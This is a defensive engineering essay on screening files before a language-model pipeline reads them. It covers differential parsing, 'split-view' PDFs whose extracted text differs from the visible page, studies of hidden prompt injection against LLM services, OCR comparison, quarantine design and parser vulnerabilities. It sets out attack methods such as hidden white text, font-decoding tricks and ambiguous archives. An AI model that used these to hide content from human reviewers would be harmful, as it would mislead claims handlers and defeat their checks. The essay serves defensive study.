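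Requiring each file to pass a structural check raises an old dispute about how strictly software should treat mistakes in its input. In 1980, Jon Postel wrote in a specification for TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, that programs should be conservative in what they do and liberal in what they accept. This helped machines with independently written software to communicate, because a small mistake in one program didn't stop others from exchanging data with it. PDF viewers do something similar when they repair a damaged file and display it without a warning.

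Martin Thomson and David Schinazi argue in RFC 9413, a 2023 document on maintaining internet protocols, that such tolerance does damage over time. If receivers accept a faulty message, the sender gets no sign of the fault. Other programs come to depend on the fault, and anyone writing a new receiver has to tolerate it too. Faults get fixed when receivers treat them as fatal errors.

Researchers in language-theoretic security make a related argument about attacks. They treat a program's valid inputs as a formal language with a grammar, and want the program to check the whole input against that grammar before it acts on any part. Otherwise, one part of the program may rely on a property that no other part has checked. For example, a file might declare an inner object to be larger than the object that contains it. A program that reserves memory for the outer object and then copies in the inner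 one will overwrite other data.

In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, Bratus draws similar conclusions from SafeDocs, a document-security programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. He recommends simple formats in which software treats every deviation from the specification as fatal. He also recommends that programmers describe the format in a machine-readable model, including the relationships between its parts, and generate the parser from that model instead of writing it by hand.

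Bratus also opposes "input sanitisation", by which he means scanning for known bad sequences and changing them into something presumed safe. He says attackers can bypass it, or even use it to turn harmless input into harmful input. Suppose a filter deletes the forbidden sequence "ab" wherever it finds it. Given "aabb", it deletes the middle two letters and leaves "ab", the sequence it was meant to remove, because it doesn't check the whole result after changing part of the input.

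The Australian Signals Directorate, by contrast, requires sanitisation in ISM-1287, such as removing macros from Office files and JavaScript from PDFs. The conflict is smaller if the software parses the whole document and writes a new one without the macros, rather than deleting suspicious bytes in place, although the parser can still make mistakes. The Directorate also requires conversion in ISM-1286, for example from PDF to plain text, which leaves fewer places to hide active content. Neither step removes a planted instruction written in ordinary words. The insurer should treat the output of either step as a new file and inspect it from the beginning.

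Bratus wrote his advice for military sensor systems, whose designers can control the software at both ends. An insurer can't control the software its policyholders use, and many legitimate files break the rules of their formats. At most about a tenth of Hugging Face's web PDFs had a serious parsing error, but the share with any deviation could be higher. If a strict validator rejected 10% of the insurer's 6,000 daily PDFs, reviewing them would cost $9,000 a day, compared with $900 if it rejected 1%.

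The insurer can measure its own rate by running the validator on a random sample of 1,000 PDFs before enforcing the rule. If 5% failed, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. Bratus lists two resources that would help researchers measure the rate more widely: a collection of about eight million real PDFs and the Arlington PDF Model, a detailed description of the objects in a PDF.

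Thomson and Schinazi's argument is also weaker when applied to a mailbox. They favour fatal errors because someone who maintains the software will see them and fix it. A policyholder whose ten-year-old scanner produces faulty PDFs can't fix the scanner, and its manufacturer will probably never hear about the problem, so refusing her claim would punish her without improving the format.

The insurer can instead tolerate faults that leave only one possible reading, such as a missing end-of-file marker, and reject those that could lead two programs to read different text. A tolerant parser, running in isolation, reads the faulty PDF and writes a new one that passes the strict validator. The pipeline inspects the new file and passes it on, while the original stays in quarantine. The HTML standard offers a precedent, since it now specifies how to interpret even a badly malformed page so that different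 browsers should reach the same result.

Rewriting can lose content, so the pipeline should compare the page counts and images of the two versions before releasing the new one. If a page is missing or looks different, the file stays unresolved and a reviewer opens the original.

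## Files that different programs read differently

The text a parser extracts from a PDF may differ from the words on the page, so a PDF can pass the allowlist and the strict validator and still mislead the insurer. The three-verdict function holds a file if the parser returned too little, but here the parser returns a full page of plausible text, the scanner reads all of it, and the verdict is clean. A similar problem can occur when the program that inspects a file and the program that later uses it find different contents in the same bytes.

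### Two formats in one file, two contents in one archive

Some formats tolerate so much unrelated data that one file can be valid in two of them. *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (Jana and Shmatikov, 2012) describes a file that is a valid archive in both ZIP and TAR, a format common on Unix systems. Its contents depend on which program opens it. If a detector returns only one label, the file goes to only one parser, so the scanner may never read the contents that an employee later unpacks.

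Jana and Shmatikov found 45 ways to exploit differences in how programs detect a file's type or parse it, and tested them on 36 antivirus products. All 36 were vulnerable, and one exploit got past 35 of them. The viruses were simple ones the products already recognised, and the researchers changed only the data that describes a file's structure. Those product versions are long obsolete, but a 2026 Tom's Hardware article, *Zombie ZIP vulnerability lets compressed malware leisurely stroll past 95% of antivirus*, describes a similar trick.

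Programs can also read a file differently when it is merely damaged. Jana and Shmatikov gave three Linux programs a TAR archive whose header overstated the length of the file inside. 7-Zip couldn't extract the contents, while GNU tar extracted them with a warning. File Roller, which runs GNU tar behind a graphical window, treated the warning as a failure. If the insurer inspects archives with 7-Zip and an employee opens them with GNU tar, the rule quarantines this archive because 7-Zip extracts nothing. The rule doesn't protect the insurer when both programs extract something but the contents differ.

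Programs can read the same ZIP archive differently because it describes its contents in two places. As heise online's *Archive abysses* explains, a central directory lists the files, and each file also has its own header with information needed to unpack it. If the directory and a header disagree, one program may use the directory and another the header.

*My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 ZIP parsers written in 19 programming languages. The researchers sorted the differences into 14 types, 10 of them new, and built sample archives for each type. According to the paper's appendix, 1,221 of the 1,225 pairs of parsers disagreed on at least one type. The samples were deliberately ambiguous, so parsers will disagree far less often on ordinary archives. But a sender who knows which two parsers an insurer uses has a good chance of finding an archive that the two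 read differently. The researchers used such archives to get past secure email gateways. They also falsified the content of office documents, which are stored as ZIP archives.

Email has the same weakness. Chen (2026), in *Defensive Handling of MIME Parsing Ambiguities in Email Delivery*, notes that gateways and mail programs often use different parsers and recover from errors differently. Andarzian, in *Email smuggling with differential fuzzing of MiME parsers*, gives the example of a message with two conflicting statements about its encoding. The mail program Evolution followed one, and the spam filter SpamAssassin followed the other. Andarzian found many such differences but few that an attacker could exploit, so an insurer that held every message on which two parsers disagreed would hold a lot of harmless mail.

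Jana and Shmatikov argue that writing a scanner that imitates every other program's parser is close to impossible, because it would have to copy their bugs as well. They suggest that a parser with few privileges should read the file once and send its output to the scanner, and that the rest of the application should use only that output. An insurer can do this more easily than an antivirus company because it controls the whole pipeline. It can unpack an archive once, inspect the extracted files and pass them on without the original archive. Even with a single parse, the parser's output can differ from what a person sees on the page, which matters most for PDFs.

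### Why the text of a PDF can differ from the page

A PDF viewer draws a letter by using a numeric code from the page to look up a shape in the font. A program that extracts text normally looks up the character for that code in a separate table, which the PDF standard does not require to agree with the shapes. If the table is missing, the program has to infer the character from the shape's name or from the code itself, and programs do this differently. A PDF can also contain replacement text for a passage, which helps screen readers and people who copy text from the page.

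In *Semantic Integrity Failures in Document-to-LLM Supply Chains*, Liu and Ming (2026) call a document with two such versions a "split-view PDF". They define two properties an extractor should have. Let V(D) be the set of claims a person can see in document D, and X(D) the set of claims in the extracted text.

- The extraction is sound if X(D) contains no material claim that is missing from V(D) or contradicts it.
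- It is complete if X(D) omits nothing in V(D) whose absence would change the outcome of a later task.

A claim is material if adding, removing or contradicting it changes the correct summary or answer.

When the parser returns zero elements, X(D) is the empty set. This result is sound because it contains no false claims, but if the page has any material content, it is as incomplete as a result can be. Holding empty results catches this case, and counting pages catches some smaller omissions, but neither check tests soundness. If a builder's invoice shows a total of $1,480 and the parser returns $7,480, the pipeline admits the file because the parser has returned as many elements as it would for a correct reading.

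Liu and Ming found 25 ways the page and the text can differ. They call these extraction gaps and group them into four families.

| Family | Gaps | What a person sees | What a parser may return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 3 | Ordinary text | Different text, taken from the file's own tables or replacement text |
| Hidden semantic injection | 11 | A page without the extra text | The visible text plus text that the viewer hides |
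| Reading-order split | 3 | Words in their normal order | The same words in another order |
| Font-decoding split | 8 | Ordinary text | Wrong characters, inferred from incomplete font data |

A filter that removes hidden text can help only with the second family, because in the others all the text on the page is visible. A reading-order split can still cause errors in a table of repair costs, where it may attach the plastering price to the plumbing.

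Liu and Ming worked from the Arlington PDF Model to find the gaps. They generated 532 groups of test files and ran them through several open-source PDF programs. The programs drew the page or extracted the text differently for 154 groups, and the extracted text differed for 72 of those. Many of the 72 had the same cause, and grouping them by cause left 25. Liu and Ming do not claim the list is complete.

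### Which parsers and services returned the wrong text

Each gap caused at least one of the 16 PDF-processing programs that Liu and Ming tested to return the wrong text. Adobe Acrobat did so for 9 gaps, the fewest, and Pdfium for 22, the most. PDFBox, which Tika uses, did so for 18, and Unstructured's library in its text mode for 17.

These counts exclude cases where a program returned nothing or raised an error. Liu and Ming treat those as availability failures, so Acrobat's low score partly reflects files it couldn't export as text. Such failures would be preferable at the insurer's mailbox, because the pipeline could detect them and hold the file.

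Liu and Ming then sent one-page PDFs to seven commercial language-model services, using the versions available in March 2026. They asked for a summary or for a short answer, such as a review code printed on the page. The altered text contained false but harmless claims and no instructions to the model. The number of gaps, out of 25, that changed the model's output in at least one of ten attempts ranged from 12 for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4. The output changed at least once for 169 combinations of service, gap and task, and for 161 of those it changed in at least eight of ten attempts. In 1,260 control runs with the gaps removed, no model produced a false claim.

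Training a model to ignore instructions inside documents would not have prevented these errors. The extracted text contained no such instructions, and the model reported its contents accurately.

The software that prepares the document mattered more than the model. Three Anthropic models of very different ability, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, were exposed to the same 15 gaps, while GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 through OpenAI's interface and 17 through Microsoft's Azure. Running a model locally didn't remove the problem, because the desktop programs Ollama and LM Studio use their own PDF extractors, which had 16 and 17 gaps respectively. These counts are from the spring, and a vendor can change its parser without renaming its model. An insurer that has tested one route to a model should not assume that another route gives the same text.

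With one-page files, Gemini's web chat was exposed to none of the 25 gaps, apparently because it worked from images of the pages. The result was the same at 40 and 80 pages, but at 120 pages, with the altered page at the end, 21 gaps succeeded. Liu and Ming infer that the service switches to text extraction for long documents, perhaps to save money, and report that it does not notify the user. The protection therefore fails open when a document is long enough. A pipeline that relies on page images should hold a document that is too long to process that way, or pay for the processing.

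An earlier, smaller test points in the same direction. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, put a sentence into a paper in ordinary black type, in white type on a white background and in type too small to notice. ChatGPT and PyMuPDF returned all three versions, while Gemini's web service returned only the black one. Mistral OCR, a commercial text-recognition product, returned all three from the PDF but only the black one from images of the pages. A product with "OCR" in its name may therefore return text that a person wouldn't see.

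### What a check on the extracted text misses

A parser usually discards the colour, size and position of the words it returns, so a scanner that receives only the words can't detect that a sentence was white text on a white background. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) tested how useful this lost evidence is.

The dataset contains 29,322 one-page PDFs generated from 4,983 base documents, using fourteen templates such as invoices, notices and memos. Of these PDFs, 9,774 contained a hidden instruction and 19,548 did not. Many of the harmless files were matched controls, each derived from the same base document as a harmful file. Without such controls, a detector could score well by recognising traces of the software that inserted the instructions.

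PromptGuard, Meta's classifier for prompt injection, received only the extracted text and caught 25.2% of the harmful files. The researchers' own "hybrid" detector also used evidence from the PDF's drawing commands, such as text outside the page or in very small type. On 2,919 test files, it missed 2 of the 973 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.960. It scored the harmful file higher than its matched control in all 973 pairs.

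The drawing commands weren't enough on their own, since the better of two detectors that used only these had an F1 of 0.651. A simple word-counting model scored perfectly, but the researchers discounted the result because the model had partly learned to recognise marker words that their generator put around each hidden instruction. Real attackers would have no reason to include these words.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian warn against applying the hybrid detector's score to real mail. All the files were synthetic, and the tests did not include scans or attackers who adapt to the detector. Results varied when they tested the detector on a family of attacks left out of its training. For instructions spelled out by the first letters of lines, it ranked the harmful file above its control in only 42.4% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance.

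Even if the score did carry over, most of the files the insurer held would be harmless. The detector wrongly flagged 4% of harmless files, which would be about 240 of the insurer's 6,000 daily PDFs. If 5 of the 6,000 contained hidden instructions and the detector caught them all, about 2% of the flagged files would be harmful. With the earlier figures of $15 a review and reviewers catching 90% of harmful files, holding the flagged files would save money if each harmful file let through cost more than about $820. If only one PDF a day were harmful, the threshold would be about $4,000.

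### Comparing the page with the extracted text

A more direct test is to turn the page into an image, run OCR on it, and compare the result with the parser's text. Liu and Ming discuss this kind of comparison as a longer-term defence, and *PhantomLint* (2025) uses a version called the OCR Consistency Test. The pipeline holds the file if the two texts differ in a way that could change a decision.

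Suppose the builder's invoice produces these results. The lines are invented.

| OCR of the page image | Text from the parser | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Replace burst pipe, 6 hours | Replace burst pipe, 6 hours | Match |
| Plaster and pa1nt ceiling | Plaster and paint ceiling | Probable OCR error, ignore |
| Deposit paid $500 | (nothing) | Missing claim, hold |
| Total due $1,480 | Total due $7,480 | Contradicted claim, hold |
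| (nothing) | Insurer has approved this invoice in full | Added claim, hold |

The third line is a failure of completeness, and the last two are failures of soundness. Any one of them leaves the invoice unresolved.

A single similarity score for the page would miss the altered digit in the total. If OCR misreads one character in 200, a page of 2,000 characters will contain about ten errors, and one more would barely change the score. The comparison should therefore tolerate small spelling differences in ordinary words but require amounts, dates, names and account numbers to match exactly. It should also compare word order, at least within tables, because the page and the text still contain the same words after a reading-order split.

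Exact matching of numbers also causes false alarms. If OCR misreads one digit in 1,000 and an invoice has 40 digits that matter, about 4% of legitimate invoices will fail. If all 6,000 daily PDFs were like this, the insurer would hold 235 a day, and reviewing them would cost about $3,500. The pipeline should first enlarge the disputed part of the page and try a second OCR program. If that settled nine cases out of ten, the daily cost would fall to about $350. Blurred faxes and handwriting would still fail often.

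*PhantomLint* reduces false alarms by applying the comparison only to text that might be a prompt for a language model. Looking for prompts alone would flag an article that quotes many of them to explain prompt injection, but the comparison clears it because the quotes are visible. A hidden but innocent caption isn't flagged because it doesn't look like a prompt. The altered invoice total, "Total due $7,480", would get through for the same reason, so an insurer that pays money based on extracted figures needs to compare the figures as well.

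The comparison is also slow. On a desktop computer, Liu and Ming needed over 20 seconds to render and OCR an average academic paper. At that rate, 6,000 PDFs of that length would take more than 33 hours, though most letters are shorter. Their alternative scanner checks the PDF's structure for signs of the 25 gaps without rendering it. It took less than 0.3 seconds per paper, or under half an hour for 6,000.

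The structural scanner also raises false alarms. On 5,000 ordinary PDFs from the web, its high-confidence warnings affected at most about 1% of files, which would be up to 59 of the insurer's PDFs a day. On 4,722 academic papers, it gave a high-confidence warning about font decoding for 6.8%, probably because of the fonts that typesetting software embeds. The conference reviewers of Liu and Ming's paper pointed out that the scanner's rules are rigid, so an operator can't reduce false alarms by accepting a few more missed attacks.

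An insurer could save most of the computing time by running the structural scanner on every PDF and the full comparison only on those it flags. However, the scanner's perfect result on the 25 gaps came from the same files that its rules target, so it might miss a new kind of gap. The insurer should therefore also run the full comparison on any PDF that supplies an amount or a bank account for a payment.

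Some files, such as scans with a text layer, legitimately contain text that the page doesn't show. A rule against all invisible text would hold every such scan, whereas the comparison passes a scan if its text layer matches the picture. If an old or inaccurate OCR program has left the layer full of mistakes, the pipeline can discard the layer and use its own OCR text.

Hidden layers are harder to judge. An architect's plan may have its wiring layer switched off, and a leaflet may keep each language on a separate layer. The parser may return text from every layer, so the comparison will report many added words. If the claims handler needs only what the page shows, the pipeline can index the visible layers and record that others exist, and no reviewer has to open the file. If the wiring matters to the claim, someone should switch that layer on and save a new copy, which the pipeline can inspect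 like any other file.

Accessibility text raises a similar problem. A policyholder's PDF may include a description of a photograph for people who use a screen reader, such as "water stain on kitchen ceiling". The description doesn't appear on the printed page, so the comparison will flag it even if it is accurate. A dishonest claimant could also describe a photograph of a small stain as "ceiling completely destroyed", and a sighted claims handler would never see those words. The insurer should keep the description in the original for anyone who needs it, but leave it out of the model's text until a reviewer has compared it with the picture.

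## How a quarantine works, what it costs and how to test it

Any of the checks described so far can send a file to quarantine.

### Eight states and one invariant

The pipeline keeps a record for every file it receives, and each record is always in one of eight states.

| State | What has happened | Possible next states | Can later programs read the file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | The file has arrived in storage | Inspecting | No |
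| Inspecting | A parser or scanner is working on it | Clean, harmful, unresolved | No |
| Clean | Inspection covered the whole file and found nothing | None | Yes |
| Harmful | Inspection found something | Released, rejected | No |
| Unresolved | Inspection was incomplete | Inspecting, released, rejected, expired | No |
| Released | A named person approved the file | None | Yes |
| Rejected | A named person refused it | None | No |
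| Expired | Nobody decided before the deadline | None | No |

An invariant is a condition that has to hold at every moment, even while something is going wrong. In a fail-closed quarantine, the invariant is that later programs can read a file only if its state is clean or released. This takes only a few lines to enforce:

```python
READABLE = {"clean", "released"}

def process(record, data):
    record.digest = sha256(data)
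    record.state = "inspecting"
    try:
        state, reason = inspect_in_sandbox(data, seconds=300)
    except Exception as error:
        state, reason = "unresolved", type(error).__name__
    record.reason = reason
    record.state = state

def may_read(record, data):
    return (record is not None
            and record.state in READABLE
            and record.digest == sha256(data))
```

The `sha256` function computes a hash, a short code that changes if even one byte of the file changes. `inspect_in_sandbox` runs the parser and the scanner in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions, and stops them after five minutes. If they crash or run out of time, the function raises an error and the file becomes unresolved. If the power fails during the inspection, the lines after it never run, so the state stays at "inspecting". A file with no record fails the first condition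 in `may_read`. In each case the file is unreadable, and the programmer didn't have to foresee the failure.

A separate program should check every few minutes for files stuck in "inspecting" and mark them unresolved. It should also limit attempts, perhaps to three per file, because some files crash the parser every time.

The code above lacks a necessary check that refuses any change of state the table doesn't list. Suppose a reviewer rejects a file while a slow inspection is still running. If the file then passes inspection, the code would replace "rejected" with "clean", and the index would admit it.

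The invariant has to cover copies too. If the parser leaves extracted text or a page image in a shared folder, a later program can read the contents of a held file without opening the file.

### Storage, labels and hashes

The simplest arrangement uses two stores. Incoming files go into an intake store that only the inspection programs can open. When a file is marked clean or released, the pipeline copies it to a delivery store. The indexing program has credentials only for the delivery store, so a bug in that program can't expose a held file.

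AWS re:Post's *Automate file sorting after Amazon GuardDuty Malware Protection for S3 scans* outlines a version of this for S3, Amazon's cloud storage service. GuardDuty, Amazon's security service, scans each new file for malware. A small program then copies the file to a clean store, or to a quarantine store if GuardDuty found a threat, and deletes the original. An insurer that builds this should quarantine the file on every result except "no threats found", including results the programmer has never seen.

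A single store can also work if permission to read a file depends on its label. GuardDuty can tag each file with its scan result. AWS's *Using tag-based access control (TBAC) with Malware Protection for S3* supplies a policy that blocks everyone but the scanner from reading a file unless it is tagged "NO_THREATS_FOUND", so untagged files are blocked too. The policy also stops other users from writing the tag. S3 allows ten tags on a file by default, and if a file already has ten, GuardDuty can't add its own. A harmless file then stays locked, but the invariant still holds.

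Microsoft's equivalent scanner, Defender for Storage, also writes its results to tags. Microsoft warns that anyone with permission to edit the tags can change the results, and advises against using tags as the only security control. Applications can read a file before the scan finishes unless the operator sets an access condition that prevents it.

These conditions are easy to get wrong. In *Handling non-existent tags in ABAC conditions for Azure Storage Account*, a question on a Microsoft forum, Ma (2024) described a condition that let an application read any file whose scan tag wasn't "Malicious". Older, untagged files stayed unreadable, and Ma wanted to open them. The accepted answer was to tag them "Not Scanned" and allow that value. Defender now labels files it can't read "Not scanned", so a condition that allows this value could also admit encrypted files. Ma's original condition had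 the same weakness, because it allowed files tagged "Error".

A reviewer shouldn't release a file by changing the scanner's tag to "NO_THREATS_FOUND". That would make the record false, and nobody could later count the files people had released without a complete scan. It is better to leave the tag alone, copy the file to the delivery store and record the release separately. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026) recommends that transfer logs show who authorised a transfer, what moved, where, when, why and how. It also requires organisations to verify part of these logs every month.

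The release should apply to one hash, not to a file name. Suppose a builder uploads "invoice.pdf" to the insurer's website, a reviewer releases it, and the builder then uploads a different file with the same name. A release tied to the name would let the new file through unchecked.

A program can also attach a verdict to the wrong version of a file by accident. According to AWS's *Supportability of Amazon S3 features*, if someone uploads two versions in quick succession, GuardDuty scans both but may not start the scans in order. A program that keeps only the latest result for each filename might then give the new version the old version's verdict. Each result includes a version number and an "ETag", a code that identifies the contents (AWS, *Monitoring S3 object scans with Amazon EventBridge*), so the program can match each verdict to the right version. An ETag isn't always a hash of the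 file's bytes, so the pipeline should also compute its own hash.

The quarantine should keep the original bytes, since a reviewer may need them and they may be evidence in a claim. Storing them in a form that ordinary programs won't open reduces the chance of an accident. *Smooks DFDL Filter in a Cross Domain Solution* (Claude, 2021), a post on the Smooks data-processing project's blog, describes a filter for military images. If an image breaks the format's rules, the filter converts its bytes to a string of hexadecimal digits and sends them to a separate output for a person to examine. The reviewer can reverse the conversion to recover the original and check its hash.

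### What two cloud scanners return

AWS's *Monitoring S3 object scans in Malware Protection for S3* lists five GuardDuty scan results and a reason for each skipped scan. Defender has four labels, and Microsoft also explains a longer list of numbered errors. The table compares the main cases.

| What happened | GuardDuty for S3 | Defender for Storage | State in the insurer's pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
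| Scan found nothing | NO_THREATS_FOUND | No threats found | Clean, if the other checks agree |
| Scan found malware | THREATS_FOUND | Malicious | Harmful |
| Password-protected file | UNSUPPORTED (PASSWORD_PROTECTED) | SAM259210 | Unresolved |
| File too large | UNSUPPORTED (OBJECT_SIZE_LIMIT_EXCEEDED) | SAM259206 | Unresolved |
| Archive nested too deeply | UNSUPPORTED (EXTRACTED_LEVEL_LIMIT_EXCEEDED) | SAM259211 | Unresolved |
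| Scanner lacks permission | ACCESS_DENIED | SAM259203 | Unresolved |
| Internal error | FAILED | SAM259201 | Unresolved |

Both products therefore distinguish an unread file from a harmless one, but a carelessly written program can lose the distinction. Microsoft labels files of an unsupported type and some encrypted files "Not scanned", and includes that label in a group of results called "success states". A program that admitted every file with a success state would admit these files, and known malware too, because "Malicious" is in the same group.

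Some unread files get no special code. If a sender encrypts a file with Amazon's encryption tool before uploading it, GuardDuty can't detect the encryption and scans the file as an ordinary one, presumably reporting no threats. Microsoft says that Defender may not detect encryption in PDFs, and that some files get no result if too many arrive at once. The insurer's own encryption test has to catch the encrypted files that these scanners miss. The invariant covers the files with no result, because it treats them as unreadable.

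Codes also change. In July 2025, Vela announced in *Defender for Storage* that Microsoft would reword Defender's error messages and remove the quotation marks around them. A program that looked for the exact old text would stop recognising the errors. In December, Microsoft removed the message for corrupt data. After such changes, a pipeline that holds only files with listed errors could let unread files through, as a list of forbidden file types can.

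Even a correct "no threats found" result covers only malware. The photographed letter and the builder's drawing would both get that result, although neither scanner checks for instructions to a language model. The insurer should treat the cloud scanner's result as one condition for marking a file "clean" and keep its own record of the overall verdict.

### Blocking a file or holding it

Blocking refuses a file and leaves the sender to try again, while quarantine keeps the file and requires someone to decide what to do with it. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's rules, a gateway blocks a PDF that nobody can unlock, just as it blocks a virus (ISM-0651), and quarantines for review only files that it has read and found suspicious (ISM-0652).

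The Directorate has a different rule, ISM-1778, for data that someone brings in by hand, for example on a memory stick. It requires everything that fails a security check to be quarantined until someone has reviewed it. This may be because the person who brought the data can answer questions about it, whereas a gateway usually has little information about the sender.

Blocking works well if the sender finds out at once and can easily send another copy. If a policyholder uploads a locked PDF through the insurer's website, the page can reject it within seconds and ask for an unlocked one. She can fix the problem while she still has the file open, without involving a reviewer. A repair company's billing system can likewise respond to an error code by sending the invoice again. Blocking is also the better choice for an organisation with nobody to review files, because quarantined files would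 sit unreviewed and eventually be lost.

Quarantine suits an emailed claim. The policyholder may not see a refusal for days, she may have thrown away the paper original, and the date her letter arrived may affect the claim. Keeping the file preserves the evidence and lets the insurer try another parser.

The sender should be told when a file is held, as well as when it is refused. Broadcom says Symantec's gateway can replace an unreadable attachment with a text notice and email the sender. Replying to the address on the message is risky because a spammer may have forged it, in which case the notice would go to a stranger. The insurer can instead write to the address it has on record for the policyholder.

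Lawyers have dealt with unreadable files for years. In discovery, each side of a lawsuit may have to search its documents and hand over the relevant ones. The software that extracts the text for searching usually also produces an exception report, which lists the files it couldn't process and the reasons, such as a password or damage. Staff work through the list, asking for passwords and trying other programs. If a relevant file still can't be opened or converted, the other side often receives a numbered placeholder page. Both sides then know the file exists and can argue about whether more work on it is worth the money.

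An insurer could use its reason codes to produce the same kind of report for each claim. Finding no mention of a leak in 40 documents is weaker evidence if three others are on the exception report.

### How much work the queue creates

Reason codes also determine what the pipeline should try before referring a file to a person. Microsoft describes several of Defender's errors, such as internal faults and most timeouts, as temporary, so the pipeline should retry those scans later. Rescanning a password-protected file is useless and can cost money, because Microsoft charges for scans that fail on a password but not for those that time out.

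Suppose the automatic steps (retries, OCR and trying passwords) resolve 80% of the insurer's 300 unresolved files a day. That leaves 60 for staff, including the 20 locked files whose passwords the pipeline couldn't find. If each takes ten minutes, the 60 files take 10 staff hours a day.

At $15 each, the reviews cost the insurer $900 a day. If the five harmful files are spread evenly among all the files, the pipeline settles four of them automatically and sends one to the reviewers. On average, the scanner catches 3.8 of the four and the reviewers catch 0.9 of the one, so the insurer pays about $190 for each harmful file stopped. If the senders are careful enough to get all five sent to the reviewers, that figure rises to $200. Without the automatic steps, it would be $1,000.

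Under Little's law, the average number of files waiting in a queue equals the average number arriving per day multiplied by the average wait in days, provided the queue isn't steadily growing or shrinking. With 60 arrivals a day and a mean wait of 1.5 days, an average of 90 files are waiting. An operator can also estimate the average wait by dividing the number of files in the queue by the number arriving per day, without tracing individual files.

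The average wait can hide serious delays. If 50 of the 60 files wait about five hours and the other ten wait eight days, the average is still 1.5 days, so the operator should also watch the age of the oldest file.

Two reviewers who each spend six hours a day on the queue can handle 72 files a day, 12 more than arrive. If one is away for a week, the other handles 36 a day and the queue grows by 24 a day, or 120 over five working days. Clearing that backlog takes both reviewers ten working days. If the automatic steps settled 70% of files instead of 80%, the two reviewers would get 90 files a day, which is 15 hours of work, and the queue would keep growing.

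### Floods, tired reviewers and urgent files

With capacity for only 12 extra files a day, the two reviewers would need 250 working days to clear a flood of 3,000 junk files. A cap on each sender helps, as does grouping files with the same hash so that one decision covers all identical copies, but an attacker can defeat the grouping by changing one byte in each copy. A better protection is a separate queue, with its own reviewer, for files that come from a known policyholder's address and quote an open claim. A flood from unknown senders then delays only the files in the main queue. If the storage fills up, the mail server should temporarily refuse new messages, because most senders' servers will keep trying for several days.

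Reviewers may also become inattentive. If one of the day's 60 files is harmful, each of the two reviewers sees a harmful file about once every two working days, and a reviewer who approved everything would be right 98% of the time. The hold-or-release rule assumed that reviewers catch 90% of harmful files. If habit reduced that to 60%, holding a file would pay only if a harmful one cost more than $1,500, up from $1,000.

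The insurer can measure how often reviewers catch harmful files by adding harmless test files that look harmful. If it adds two a day for 20 working days and the reviewers catch 36 of the 40, their catch rate is 90%, give or take about nine percentage points. The pipeline must recognise the test files so that, when a reviewer approves one, it reports the approval and keeps the file out of the index.

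The review screen should have no button that releases everything. It should show page images made in a sandbox, because opening the original could infect the reviewer's computer. A reviewer who can't open a file shouldn't be able to release it to the index, since no one would have read it.

GuardDuty stops after the first threat it finds and reports only that one. If a reviewer removes the infected file from an archive, the rest still needs a full inspection.

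Files that nobody decides on must eventually leave the queue, but they must never be released because they expired. An expired file stays unreadable until the insurer deletes it or, if the law requires, archives it. A limit of thirty days, with a reminder to the sender after five, would allow for a policyholder who is on holiday. Defender can similarly "soft delete" malicious files, so that the operator can still restore them for a set period. According to Microsoft, this period is seven days by default, and the operator can set it to anything from one day to a year. If the operator has chosen not to store scan results as tags, a restored file loses its "Malicious" tag. A pipeline that blocks only files with that tag would then admit known malware.

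A few files can't wait a day and a half. An authorised manager could release such a file to one named claims handler for 24 hours, without adding it to the index. The record would list the handler as the only permitted reader, and another reviewer would check the decision the next working day. The release should be based on the handler's request or the claim's deadline, because anyone can write "urgent" in an email's subject line. The insurer should count these releases. If one held file in ten leaves this way, staff are probably using it to avoid the queue.

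### Why parsers need isolation

Inspection is itself risky because the parser has to open unchecked files. A file can exploit a bug in the parser and make it do something its developers never intended. Recent security advisories for Apache Tika and Unstructured's library describe serious flaws of this kind, each with a public reference number that begins with "CVE".

The July 2026 advisory *CVE-2026-66755* (Allison, 2026) describes a flaw in how Tika reads ISA-Tab, a format for scientific datasets. A dataset's main file lists the names of the others, and Tika followed names that pointed outside the dataset's folder. An attacker could therefore make Tika copy the contents of any file it had permission to read on the server into the extracted text. At the insurer, this might be a file of passwords or another policyholder's letter. The attacker has to get the dataset into a folder that Tika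 later parses, and a pipeline that unpacks ZIP attachments into a folder might allow this. The flaw affected versions 1.8 to 3.3.1 and an early test release of version 4. Counting pages or elements would not have detected it, because the stolen text looks like ordinary content.

Another Tika flaw involved form data inside PDFs. SC Media reports that a malicious form could give an attacker access to sensitive internal resources. The advisory for CVE-2025-66516 warned that users were still vulnerable if they had updated Tika's PDF module, where the attack came in, but not its core, which contained the flaw.

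Before version 0.18.18 of Unstructured's library, a malicious attachment in an Outlook message file could make the library write or overwrite any file on the system, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-64712*. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64712* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw's severity as 9.8 out of 10. The MITRE record listed no known exploitation in February 2026.

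If the parser runs on the machine that stores the verdicts and can write to them, a malicious message could use this kind of flaw to change its own state to "clean", breaking the invariant. The sandbox should therefore have no access to the records. A small separate program should receive the result from the sandbox and write the new state.

Many other flaws only stop the parser from working. Apache Tika's *Security* lists past flaws in Tika and the libraries it uses, including about twenty endless or nearly endless loops and many flaws that exhaust memory. One of the loops was in an old version's reader for DWG, a common format for building drawings.

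Apache Tika's *Security Model* advises operators to assume that a hostile file may "crash, hang, or take over the parsing process". It advises them to run Tika in a sandbox with no network access, limited resources and as few permissions as possible, and never to run it in the same Java process as a search index. Tika's server doesn't check who is calling it, so the *Security Model* also recommends putting separate access controls in front of it. Tika's own settings are no substitute for these controls. Allison (2026) reports in *CVE-2026-66756* that, in a test release of version 4, one of the server's functions accepted configuration from callers even when the operator had left the relevant setting off.

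Using a new sandbox for each file prevents one file from interfering with the next. If each sandbox takes a second to start, 10,000 files a day add less than three hours of computing time, which the insurer can spread over several processors.

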